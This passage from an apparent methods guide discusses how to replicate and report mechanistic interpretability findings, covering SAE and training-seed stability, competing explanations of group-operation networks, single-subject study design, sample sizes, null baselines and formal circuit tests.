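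The tests covered only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme, and a smaller Gemma model showed little change. In separate experiments, however, steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. Steering the beginner feature on the second turn therefore does not show what steering it on the twentieth would do, even with the same user and model.

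## Do findings carry over to other training seeds and other models?

Findings partly carry over. Networks trained the same way from different starting weights often develop the same kinds of components, but in different places and combinations. In the best-studied case, a detailed explanation fitted only about half of the networks trained on the same task.

A training seed is a random number that fixes a model's starting weights, so changing it produces a different model. An SAE seed does the same for the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that a researcher later trains to read the model. Changing the SAE seed leaves the model unchanged, so any change in the features comes from the SAE. Anyone who can record a model's activations can try several SAE seeds, but very few people can afford to train a large model twice.

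### The same model with a different SAE

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the SAE seed. An SAE's features come in no particular order, so they used an algorithm that gives each feature a unique partner in the other SAE and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions *u* and *v*:

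cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The SAE uses two directions for each feature, one to detect it and one to rebuild the activation. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

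Many of the unshared features had good labels. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted the feature's activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. So a feature can have a good label and still be missing from a second SAE. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model really uses.

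The 30% figure varies with the SAEs and their training. Agreement was lower between larger SAEs and rose with longer training. It was also higher for an older design, which penalises the total amount of activation, than for the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. If a feature in one SAE had a match in *X* of the other 95, they estimated its chance of reappearing as

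*p* = *X* / 95

The average was about 0.75. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the SAEs were smaller, the model was different, and the matching rule compared only decoder directions. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing at least 95% of the time), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing at most 5% of the time).

The stable features carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable features are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while stable features more often concerned phrases, grammar or broad topics. GPT-5 classified features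 as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy, so a label is a fair guide to whether a feature would reappear.

Unstable features are not simply noise, however. They tend to lie in the same region of activation space in every SAE, even though their individual directions differ. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has features along the three axes of ordinary space:

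(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Another SAE has features along these directions, which are also at right angles to each other:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

The highest cosine between a feature in one SAE and a feature in the other is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which some of the true features shared a small space like this. Those features reappeared about a quarter of the time, and the others almost always. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, though they don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

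More training helps only up to a point. In the main setup, about 8% of features were still unstable after the SAEs had trained on 10 billion tokens. In a repeat of the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but many still received high-scoring labels. Training a second SAE can therefore catch a problem that automatic labelling misses.

How much a case finding depends on the choice of SAE varies with the claim. If adding a direction to the activations makes the model simplify its reply, that remains true of the model even if no other SAE contains the direction. The claim that the model has a feature for beginners is more doubtful, since another SAE might divide the same information differently. Negative claims are the most fragile, because a researcher who finds no feature for deception in a transcript may have used an SAE that lacked one.

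Changing the size of the SAE raises a similar problem. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some additions made the reconstruction more accurate, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others made it less accurate because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had.

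Some of the repeated features were combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one feature per object. SAE training rewards few active features, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information. When Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE on the feature directions of an existing one, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

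Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain features that aren't basic units. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In the invented programming conversation, one SAE might have a feature for "user is a beginner" and a larger one might have a feature for "beginner asking about loops". Neither description would be wrong, but a count of how often the beginner feature appears would depend on which SAE the researcher used.

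### What it means for two models to have the same component

Changing the training seed raises a harder question, because the researcher then has two networks and must decide which parts correspond. Trott proposes five ways in which components in different networks can correspond:

| Correspondence | What the two components share |
|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job, wherever they are. |
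| Position | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth. |
| Development | They appear at the same stage of training. |
| Relation | They connect to other components in the same way. |
| Configuration | They occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations. |

Function is Trott's minimal standard. The other four give more confidence that the match is real and let researchers describe differences precisely. For example, two circuits might do the same job but form at different times.

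Induction heads do well on most of these measures. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Researchers have found such heads in models of many sizes, where they appear at similar relative depths and develop similarly during training. They also work with the same kind of head, one that attends to the previous token.

Trott studied these previous-token heads in nine training seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The models read ten short stories at 16 points in their training. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of a head's attention that goes from token *i* to token *j*, and a sentence has *n* tokens, the head's score is

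*R* = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1. Trott plotted the highest score among each network's heads over training. High scores emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. The curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher level.

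The heads' positions were much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. There was some sign of a peak in the middle layers across models.

The timings agree, but less closely than the correlations suggest, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. The step number also roughly doubles between Pythia's early checkpoints, so the data can't distinguish a head that formed at step 600 from one that formed at step 900. Trott measured only where the heads attended, and notes that this does not establish what they contribute to the model's predictions.

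Researchers can draw training seeds at random, which is an advantage over conversations as a sample. If networks of a given size develop such a head under all nine seeds, the formula used earlier for conversations gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/9), or about 72%, for the share of all seeds that would produce one. The bound applies only to networks with the same architecture and training data, so it doesn't cover another company's chatbot.

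### Three explanations of the same small network

A dispute about very small networks shows how hard it can be to establish a general mechanism, even when researchers can train as many networks as they like. Each network has one hidden layer and works with the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, which form what mathematicians call a group. It receives two rearrangements and is trained to give the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Researchers can check all 14,400 possible inputs.

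Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and it is possible to assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to each rearrangement *a* so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. Such an assignment is called a representation, and this group has several. On their account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and then gives each possible answer *c* the score

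tr(ρ(*ab*) ρ(*c*⁻¹))

Here *c*⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *c*, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer. In the network they studied most closely, scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to ρ(*ab*) in the main representation ruined the network's performance.

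Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks with different seeds. The networks most often used two representations, but some used more, and the choice varied from seed to seed. They therefore distinguished between strong universality, in which similarly trained networks have the same features and circuits, and weak universality, in which the networks follow the same principles but differ in the details. They saw good evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, and concluded that "interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behavior across networks".

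In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup but disagreed about the principles. In 128 networks trained on the same task, they found that almost every neuron depended on simple facts about the rearrangements, such as whether object 1 ends up in fifth place. The set of all rearrangements with such a property is called a coset. There are 25 such facts, one for each combination of object and place, and together they identify any rearrangement. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number.

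They tested their account by intervening on the networks. When they reversed the sign of one input's contribution to the hidden layer, accuracy fell to zero, and when they reversed both inputs' contributions, it stayed at 100%, as their account predicted. They also replaced the function that sets negative values to zero with one that makes them positive, and the networks' loss fell, which the matrix account had not predicted.

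Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reconciled the two. In the most common representation, there are five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each object, and every rearrangement moves the arrows around just as it moves the objects. For one of the two inputs, what a neuron receives is

*f*(*g*) = *a* · ρ(*g*)*b*

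where *g* is the rearrangement, *b* is one object's arrow and *a* is a fixed direction. The value comes from the matrix ρ(*g*), as Chughtai and colleagues had said. But ρ(*g*)*b* is always one of the five arrows, so the value depends only on where that one object goes, as Stander and colleagues had said.

Across the 50 seeds, networks learned one representation much more often than another that uses matrices of the same size. The more common one needs at least 25 neurons for a complete circuit, while the other needs at least 100, which explains the difference.

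Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without running it on every input. A complete explanation should allow a high guarantee, because the program can take shortcuts that the explanation justifies. They trained 100 new networks, all of which were almost perfectly accurate. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time that a full check would take. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. (A failed guarantee is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the program may have made poor use of a sound idea.)

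Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and got results in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation. Although the tests could have refuted it, they could not distinguish it from a rival that made similar predictions.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the episode to argue for a public system in which researchers keep reviewing published findings. They blame the conflict on methods that could not be compared. That seems to be only a partial explanation, because all three groups used the same task and architecture. Both earlier groups had found a real regularity in the weights, but neither had worked out how the neurons combined to produce the answer.

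All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both of the regularities found earlier, but their fuller explanation worked for only about half. In many of the others, they found specific departures from it, such as missing neurons. A description of the parts can therefore hold for every network even when the explanation of how they work together does not. Someone who had trained just one network would have had roughly even odds of getting one that fit the explanation, and could not have told from the network's accuracy whether it did.

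### When there is only one model

Companies usually train a large model once, so nobody can check whether another seed would have given the same result. Trott acknowledges this problem and adds that the models available for study are not a representative sample, because developers built them for particular commercial or research purposes.

One response is to study open models. Trott points to Pythia and to OLMo 2, a family of models released with much of their training history. Such studies can show which kinds of components depend on the seed, but their findings apply to a company's chatbot only by analogy. The largest model in Trott's experiment was hundreds of times smaller than many chatbots.

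Another way to test whether a finding carries over is to check it in the company's next model. Anthropic's researchers did something like this when they looked in Claude Opus 4.6 for the rhyme planning they had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their tests worked only in Haiku, but we can't tell why from this comparison, because the two models differ in much more than their seeds.

A researcher can also limit the claim to the model studied. The narrower claim can still be important, since millions of people may be talking to that same model. It does rest on a study of one individual, and psychologists have long argued about whether such studies can be good science.

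### Many trials with few subjects

Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend experiments that make a large number of observations on a handful of people. They wrote after a project that tried to repeat 100 published psychology studies had failed in about two thirds of cases. Many reformers responded by calling for larger samples. Smith and Little point out that vision researchers often test only two or three people, frequently members of their own laboratory, and that their field shows no sign of a similar crisis. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered how forgetting slows down over time by testing only himself, and the result has held up for more than a century. (They concede that people remember the successes and forget the single-subject studies that came to nothing.)

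In such a design, each individual is a complete experiment. If three people each do thousands of trials and show the same pattern, the researcher has an original result and two replications. Testing individuals separately also avoids relying on averages, which can show a pattern that no individual has. Suppose ten people each learn a task suddenly, one on the first trial, one on the second and so on. Their average score rises by ten points per trial, although nobody learned gradually. Averaging over seeds could mislead in the same way for the previous-token heads in the smallest Pythia model. The average would show moderate attention in both layer 3 and layer 4, which might not describe any of the networks.

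Smith and Little think small samples work for only some questions. They credit the success of vision science to precise measurement, tight control of conditions, and theories that predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. Interpretability has tighter control than psychology does, but only some of its measurements are precise, because researchers can measure the effect of an intervention exactly while still guessing at what the feature represents. Few of its theories predict how large an effect should be.

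They also accept that studying how a trait varies in a population requires more individuals. *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, which discusses animal research, makes the related point that small-sample research replicates an experiment by using more than one individual. A study of one model is therefore one experiment, however many conversations it includes. The conversations can support a general-role claim about that model, but they can't show that another model would behave the same way.

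By the same standard, one conversation is a single trial. Ebbinghaus's example doesn't support relying on one trial, because he ran a vast number on himself. A claim about a general role needs trials from different conversations, so exact reruns of the same conversation don't add the trials it needs. Smith and Little warn that one trial must not strongly affect the next. This is hard to ensure with people, but language models suit this work well because a model can start each conversation with no memory of the last. Turns within a conversation are not independent in this way, so twenty turns with one user don't count as twenty trials.

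Some psychologists have drawn conclusions about people in general from one person. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued for studying brain-damaged patients one at a time. If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the two probably depend on different processes in the healthy mind. Grouping patients can hide this, because two people with the same diagnosis may have different damage.

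Generalizing from one patient with brain damage to everyone else assumes that all healthy people have roughly the same mental architecture, and that damage removes parts of the system without creating substantially new ones. Interpretability researchers need something like the second assumption when they suppress a component and draw conclusions about the intact model. That assumption can fail if the intervention activates a normally dormant pathway.

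To extend the conclusion to other models, researchers also need the first assumption. It is reasonable for people because they share a species and much of their development. For language models, researchers have to test it separately for each kind of component. Previous-token heads appeared on a similar schedule in Pythia models of four sizes, which supports a limited version of the assumption for those heads. The group-operation networks had the same architecture and task, but they differed in which representations they used and in whether the best available explanation fitted them at all.

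## What would an adequate replication look like?

An adequate replication tests a clearly stated claim on data that did not suggest it, and includes comparisons that could prove it wrong. No standard procedure exists. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, notes that researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or likely to generalise. But they have worked out most of the steps separately. The invented programming conversation, in which a "user is a beginner" feature was active just before the chatbot simplified its explanation, shows how the steps fit together. (Any results given below for this example are invented too.)

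### Stating the claim and the predictions

"This feature makes the model simplify" is too vague to test. A better version is "When someone new to programming asks this model to explain a short Python program, setting the feature to zero usually makes the first reply harder to follow." This general-role claim specifies the model, the range of inputs, the intervention and the outcome, and "usually" can mean more than half the time.

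The intervention is part of the claim because a different intervention can give a different result. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, cut one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits from 512 units to 256, and tested whether the smaller version still behaved like the original when some of the activations in both were replaced with those from a second image. The two versions agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Readers would therefore learn very little from a report that called the smaller network "faithful" without giving the swap rate.

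The researcher should then write down what the claim predicts before looking at new data. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does). To establish a role, the paper advises deriving predictions that rival accounts would not share, including predictions about what should stay the same. In the example, the obvious rival account is that the feature responds to apologies.

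| User | If the feature means "beginner" | If it means "apology" |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner who apologises | Active | Active |
| Beginner who does not | Active | Silent |
| Expert who apologises | Silent | Active |
| Expert who does not | Silent | Silent |

The original transcript belongs in the first row, where both accounts fit, and only the middle two rows can distinguish between them. The researcher might also predict that amplifying the feature will simplify replies to experts, and that suppressing it will not affect the explanation's correctness. The written plan should specify what activation level counts as active, how many conversations the study will use, and which results would count against the claim.

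### New conversations and blind raters

Suppose the researcher collects 50 new conversations for each row of the table, 200 in all, each from a different user. Ideally, these are sampled at random from real use. If privacy concerns prevent that, someone who doesn't know the hypothesis should write them, because a researcher who has studied the feature's top passages may unintentionally fill the beginners' messages with words that activate it. It would also help to add some conversations in which an expert asks for plain language. If the hypothesis is right, the model should simplify its reply there too, but the feature should stay inactive.

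Sampling equal numbers of beginners and experts helps separate the two accounts, but it gives a poor estimate of how the feature behaves in ordinary use. Suppose the feature is active in 90% of conversations with beginners and 5% of conversations with experts. In a balanced sample, about 95% of the conversations where it is active involve beginners. If only a tenth of real conversations are with beginners, that share falls to 67%.

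To test the label, raters first read each user's messages and judge whether the user is a beginner, without seeing the feature's activity. Then, for the 100 beginners, they compare two replies, one from the unmodified model and one with the feature suppressed, in random order and without knowing which is which. If the feature has no effect, they should find the suppressed reply harder to follow about half the time. With 100 pairs, the usual 5% test requires them to find it harder to follow in at least 61. If the true rate is 65%, about 85 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but a true rate of 60% would take about 194.

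Raters are unnecessary when the outcome is something a program can check, such as whether the model answered "Austin" or "Sacramento".

### Random features and null baselines

Suppressing almost any strongly active feature might make replies clumsier and so harder for raters to follow. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with random features that are about as active in the same conversations. The *p*-value is calculated as it was for random networks, so with 20 random features, the beginner feature's effect must be larger than all of theirs for *p* to fall below 0.05.

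If researchers test only one feature from the original transcript, and test it on new conversations, they don't have to correct for the thousands of features that were active in that transcript. If they test their ten best candidates, each needs a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%.

Showing that the model has learned the concept requires a comparison with features from a partly random SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* assigned random values to the part of an SAE that determines when each feature is active, and kept those values fixed. Automatic labels still predicted the activity of roughly 30% of the resulting features with a score above 0.7. A score of 0.7 for "user is a beginner" would therefore be weak evidence on its own.

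*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several baselines for large models that don't require training a new model. A researcher can randomise a single block of the network, rotate the activations at one layer in a random direction, or shuffle the labels. Shuffling the beginner and expert labels shows how well the analysis would do by chance, whereas randomising the network shows how much of the result comes from the words alone. Comparing against a randomised network can change the conclusion. For example, classifiers predicted parts of speech from every layer of BERT better than a simple guess did, but only the middle layers did better than the same layers of a randomised BERT.

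A randomised chatbot can't write a sensible reply, so this baseline tests only the label. To test whether the feature simplifies replies, the relevant comparison is with random features in the trained model.

### Interpreting the intervention

If suppressing the beginner feature has a larger effect than suppressing random ones, the feature is causally relevant, but its role may still be unclear. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region does.

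Removing a component from a language model can make it look less important than it is, because later components sometimes compensate within the same run, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unimportant. Testing several intervention strengths helps, including some close to the feature's natural range.

Comparing the four groups gives the best evidence of the feature's role. If suppression makes replies to beginners harder to follow whether or not they apologise, and doesn't change replies to apologetic experts, that is evidence against the apology account. A feature for "asks a basic question" might produce the same results in all of these tests, so distinguishing it from "user is a beginner" would take another set of conversations, perhaps with experts who ask basic questions about a language they don't normally use.

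### How many conversations?

The number depends on how much the effect varies from one conversation to another. If *s* is the standard deviation across conversations and *n* is the number of conversations, the standard error of the mean effect is *s*/√*n*. To bring it down to a fraction *r* of the mean, the researcher needs

*n* = (CV / *r*)²

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean, as before.

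| Standard deviation | Conversations for a standard error of 10% of the mean | For 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the mean | 25 | 100 |
| Equal to the mean | 100 | 400 |
| 1.5 times the mean | 225 | 900 |

The first two rows roughly match what Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small with exact scores and with a fast approximation. Effects on whole conversations may well vary more than effects on single sentences, so it is sensible to estimate the CV from a small pilot. With a standard error of 10%, the usual 95% interval extends about 20% either side of the mean.

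These formulas count independent observations, and tokens from the same conversation are not independent. Suppose there are *k* conversations of *m* tokens each, and the correlation between two tokens from the same conversation is ρ. For estimating an average, the tokens are worth only

*n*ₑ = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 conversations of 500 tokens and a correlation of 0.2, this is 10,000/100.8, or about 99. Longer conversations would hardly help, since *n*ₑ can never exceed *k*/ρ, which is 100 here. Doubling the number of conversations would double it. Even five widely spaced tokens from each of the 20 conversations would be worth about 56 independent ones if the correlation were the same.

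Activations on tokens from the same conversation can be strongly correlated. In one demonstration, a simple classifier used a small model's activations on a single token to identify which of 50 replies the token came from. It was right more than 90% of the time, against 2% for guessing. If some tokens from a conversation are in the training data and others are in the test data, a classifier for "beginner" could therefore score well by recognising the conversation. The researcher should put each whole conversation in one set or the other.

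A simpler solution is to reduce each conversation to one number before running any test. Suppose the feature's activity goes with simpler wording in 11 of 20 conversations and with more complex wording in the other 9. Pooling thousands of tokens could give a tiny *p*-value, even though 20 flips of a fair coin produce 11 or more heads about 41% of the time. If activity went with simpler wording in 18 of the 20, chance would be a poor explanation, because 20 flips produce 18 or more heads only about once in 5,000 tries.

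A researcher can't estimate variation between conversations from only one. The usual variance formula divides by *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of conversations, so here it would divide by zero. If the researcher already knew that the correlation between tokens in the same conversation was 0.2, they could calculate that 500 tokens provide about as much information as five independent ones, but they can't estimate that correlation from a single conversation.

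### Reading the results

A *p*-value just under 0.05 is a poor reason to stop collecting data. When studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level, only about a quarter of their significant *p*-values fall between 0.01 and 0.05. In attempts to replicate psychology studies, main findings with *p*-values of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and those between 0.005 and 0.05 only 28%. An interpretability researcher who gets a *p*-value of 0.03 can usually run more conversations, whereas psychologists may have trouble recruiting more people.

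Adding data until the result looks good raises the false-positive rate. If there is no effect, a researcher who tests at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first success, will still find one about 19% of the time. Asiaee addresses this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. The number of runs they require depends on how the researcher constructs them. For example, GPT-2 small uses a 13-head circuit on the Mary and John task. Showing that this circuit restores at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on average took 1,875 runs with intervals based only on the number of runs, but 102 with intervals that also accounted for how little the scores varied.

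### Formal tests for circuits

A claim about a circuit requires more evidence than a claim about one feature does, because it implies that the listed parts perform the task and the rest do not. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier research. Two came from small networks that researchers had compiled from a program, so the right circuit was known. The other four came from trained networks and covered copying repeated text, completing the documentation of a Python function, the Mary and John task and the year task.

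Three of the tests check whether a circuit is ideal. The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on individual prompts and counts how often each scores higher, allowing a split of up to 60 to 40. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is related to the full model's. The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections. To measure the effect of removing an unnecessary connection, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and then removed a connection from those paths.

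| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Copying | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass here means only that the test found no flaw, and with few prompts a test may miss one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the first two tests miss flaws. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences. It fails a circuit that always scores slightly below the model, but passes one that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half.

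Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. One checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits. To show this at the 5% level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The Mary and John circuit and the year circuit both passed, even when the random circuits were 90% of the size of the full model. They are therefore far from arbitrary, despite failing all three ideal tests. But the researchers could remove about half of the year circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the Mary and John circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful to the model.

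The other flexible test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one, much like the test of the beginner feature against random features. Oddly, on the same two tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros, so they conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

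None of these tests shows whether the researcher would have found the same circuit with slightly different data. Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the prompts at least 100 times, finding a circuit each time, and calling the result stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. The threshold is tentative, and their own resampled circuits overlapped much less than that.

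The threshold is useful as a warning but is a poor test of whether an explanation is right, since circuits with low overlap can do the same job. Resampling also can't show what would happen with kinds of prompt missing from the original data. Méloux and colleagues also recommend reporting how much the circuits' performance varies, and repeating the search with weaker and stronger interventions. For a single feature, the equivalent is to resample whole conversations and report how much the average effect changes.

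### Repeating the study on other SAEs and models

Training a second SAE with a different seed tests whether the model's "beginner" concept appears as a feature regardless of the seed. The researcher can find the most similar direction in the new SAE and run the same tests on it. If there is no good match, the results support only the claim about the intervention. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for more general structure that stays constant, such as a group of features that together carry the same information.

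To test a claim across models, the researcher needs other networks and a rule for deciding which components count as the same. Trott argues that matching components must at least share a function. The researcher must set the rule before searching, because another chatbot will also have thousands of active features, and one of them will probably have a suitable label. The researcher can use half of the conversations to choose a candidate in each new model and the other half to test it, then repeat the procedure on other training seeds of the same model, where they exist.

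Predict–Intervene–Validate, a procedure proposed by Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), covers claims about whole populations of networks. It has three stages:

1. Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and test it on networks that played no part in forming it.
2. Intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls for other explanations.
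3. Test whether the claim still holds in new conditions, without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried it on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry their internal state forward. The proposed mechanism concerned parts of that state that do not vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8% of the cases the prediction picked out were correct, and it picked out 92.0% of the cases it should have. Altering the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 attempts. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

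The most encouraging figure is that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds set in advance, which shows that the procedure can reject ideas. But the first stage would not be enough, because if each false hypothesis had a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 15 false hypotheses would pass more than half the time. The demonstration also relied on an unlimited supply of easily produced networks. For large models, the first stage will usually have to use new conversations instead of new networks, and the result will be a general-role claim.

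### What a modest claim can skip

| Step | Claims that need it | When to skip it |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and predictions | All four | Never, though a sentence may do |
| Intervene on the original conversation | Single-case, and existence if it rests on that case | When new conversations are the only evidence |
| Compare with random features | All causal claims | Only if the predicted change is too specific to be general damage |
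| Draw new conversations | General-role and cross-model | For single-case and existence claims |
| Use blind raters | Any claim whose outcome is a matter of judgement | When a program can score the outcome |
| Run a null baseline | Any claim that the model has learned the concept | When the claim is only that an intervention changes the reply |
| Try other SAE seeds | Claims that the concept is a stable feature of the model | When the claim concerns one fixed direction |
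| Try training seeds and other models | Cross-model | For the other three |

A replication of the single-case claim can be small. Suppose the researcher regenerates the original reply 50 times with the feature intact and 50 times with it suppressed, and the model uses an everyday analogy in 40 of the first set and 12 of the second. The difference is 56 percentage points, plus or minus about 16. If suppressing random features has a much smaller effect, the single-case claim is well supported, and so is the existence claim, which follows from it.

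The general-role study requires more resources, mainly people's time. For each of 100 beginners, the model generates the original reply, one with the beginner feature suppressed and 20 with random features suppressed, making 2,200 replies in total. At 500 tokens each, that is about 1.1 million tokens, a small job for anyone equipped to run the model. If three raters each spend two minutes on each of the 100 main pairs, they need ten hours in total. Rating the random-feature pairs as well would take another 200 hours, so a language model would probably have to do it. The same language model should also score the main pairs, and the researcher can check its scores against the human ratings.

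Testing one feature also takes far less compute than searching for a circuit. According to Méloux and colleagues, exact scores take two runs of the model for each connection and input. With 100 inputs, scoring one component takes 200 runs, while scoring all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small takes about 6.5 million.

### Can formal testing come too early?

The main objection is that formal testing can commit researchers to the wrong measure, as Olah and Jermyn warn. They add that standard numbers are attractive partly because they are easy to defend, since someone who presents results in a familiar format is at least recognisably doing science. In the beginner study, a researcher might measure simplicity by sentence length because it is quick and objective. If the feature actually makes the model use analogies, which often take longer sentences, a large and careful study could conclude that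 the feature does nothing.

Better statistics would not reveal that a replication used the wrong measure. Asiaee says that a guarantee about a measure doesn't show that it is the right one, and one of the digit-network experiments is an example. Three ways of measuring disagreement between the networks gave similar results under mild interventions, but under stronger ones the same network scored 0.67 on one measure and 0.58 on another, a difference too large to be sampling error.

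The objection is a good reason to delay the formal study until someone has read enough conversations to know what the feature seems to do. It is a weaker reason to skip the study, because the researcher can read a pilot set of replies, choose the measure, and then test it on conversations outside the pilot. Asking raters to explain a sample of their choices would also help. If several mention analogies and the plan measured only sentence length, the researcher has a new hypothesis that needs to be tested on new conversations.

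Testing every case finding this way would also be a waste. A team that reads 50 transcripts may have dozens of ideas and drop most of them after a quick intervention. The full study is worth doing only for the one or two that the team wants to describe as a feature's general role, or that a developer intends to rely on.

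## How are case findings reported?

Researchers often describe the experiments behind a case finding carefully, then claim more in the summary than the experiments showed. Few findings are fully replicated, so most readers have to judge them from the written report. They can do this only if the report explains how the researchers chose the case, what they compared it with and what they left untested.

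### Careful details, bolder summaries

Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about selection in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say that they chose their cases from the roughly one quarter of prompts where their method worked, and that even a successful case captures only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They call their diagrams subjective simplifications, and they published fuller graphs that readers can inspect.

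Their introduction is less guarded, and claims that the model "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" to decide its outputs. "Routinely" is a claim about frequency, which a set of chosen successes can't support; "sometimes uses" would have matched the evidence. Later in the introduction, they write that they suspect similar mechanisms beyond their examples but cannot guarantee it.

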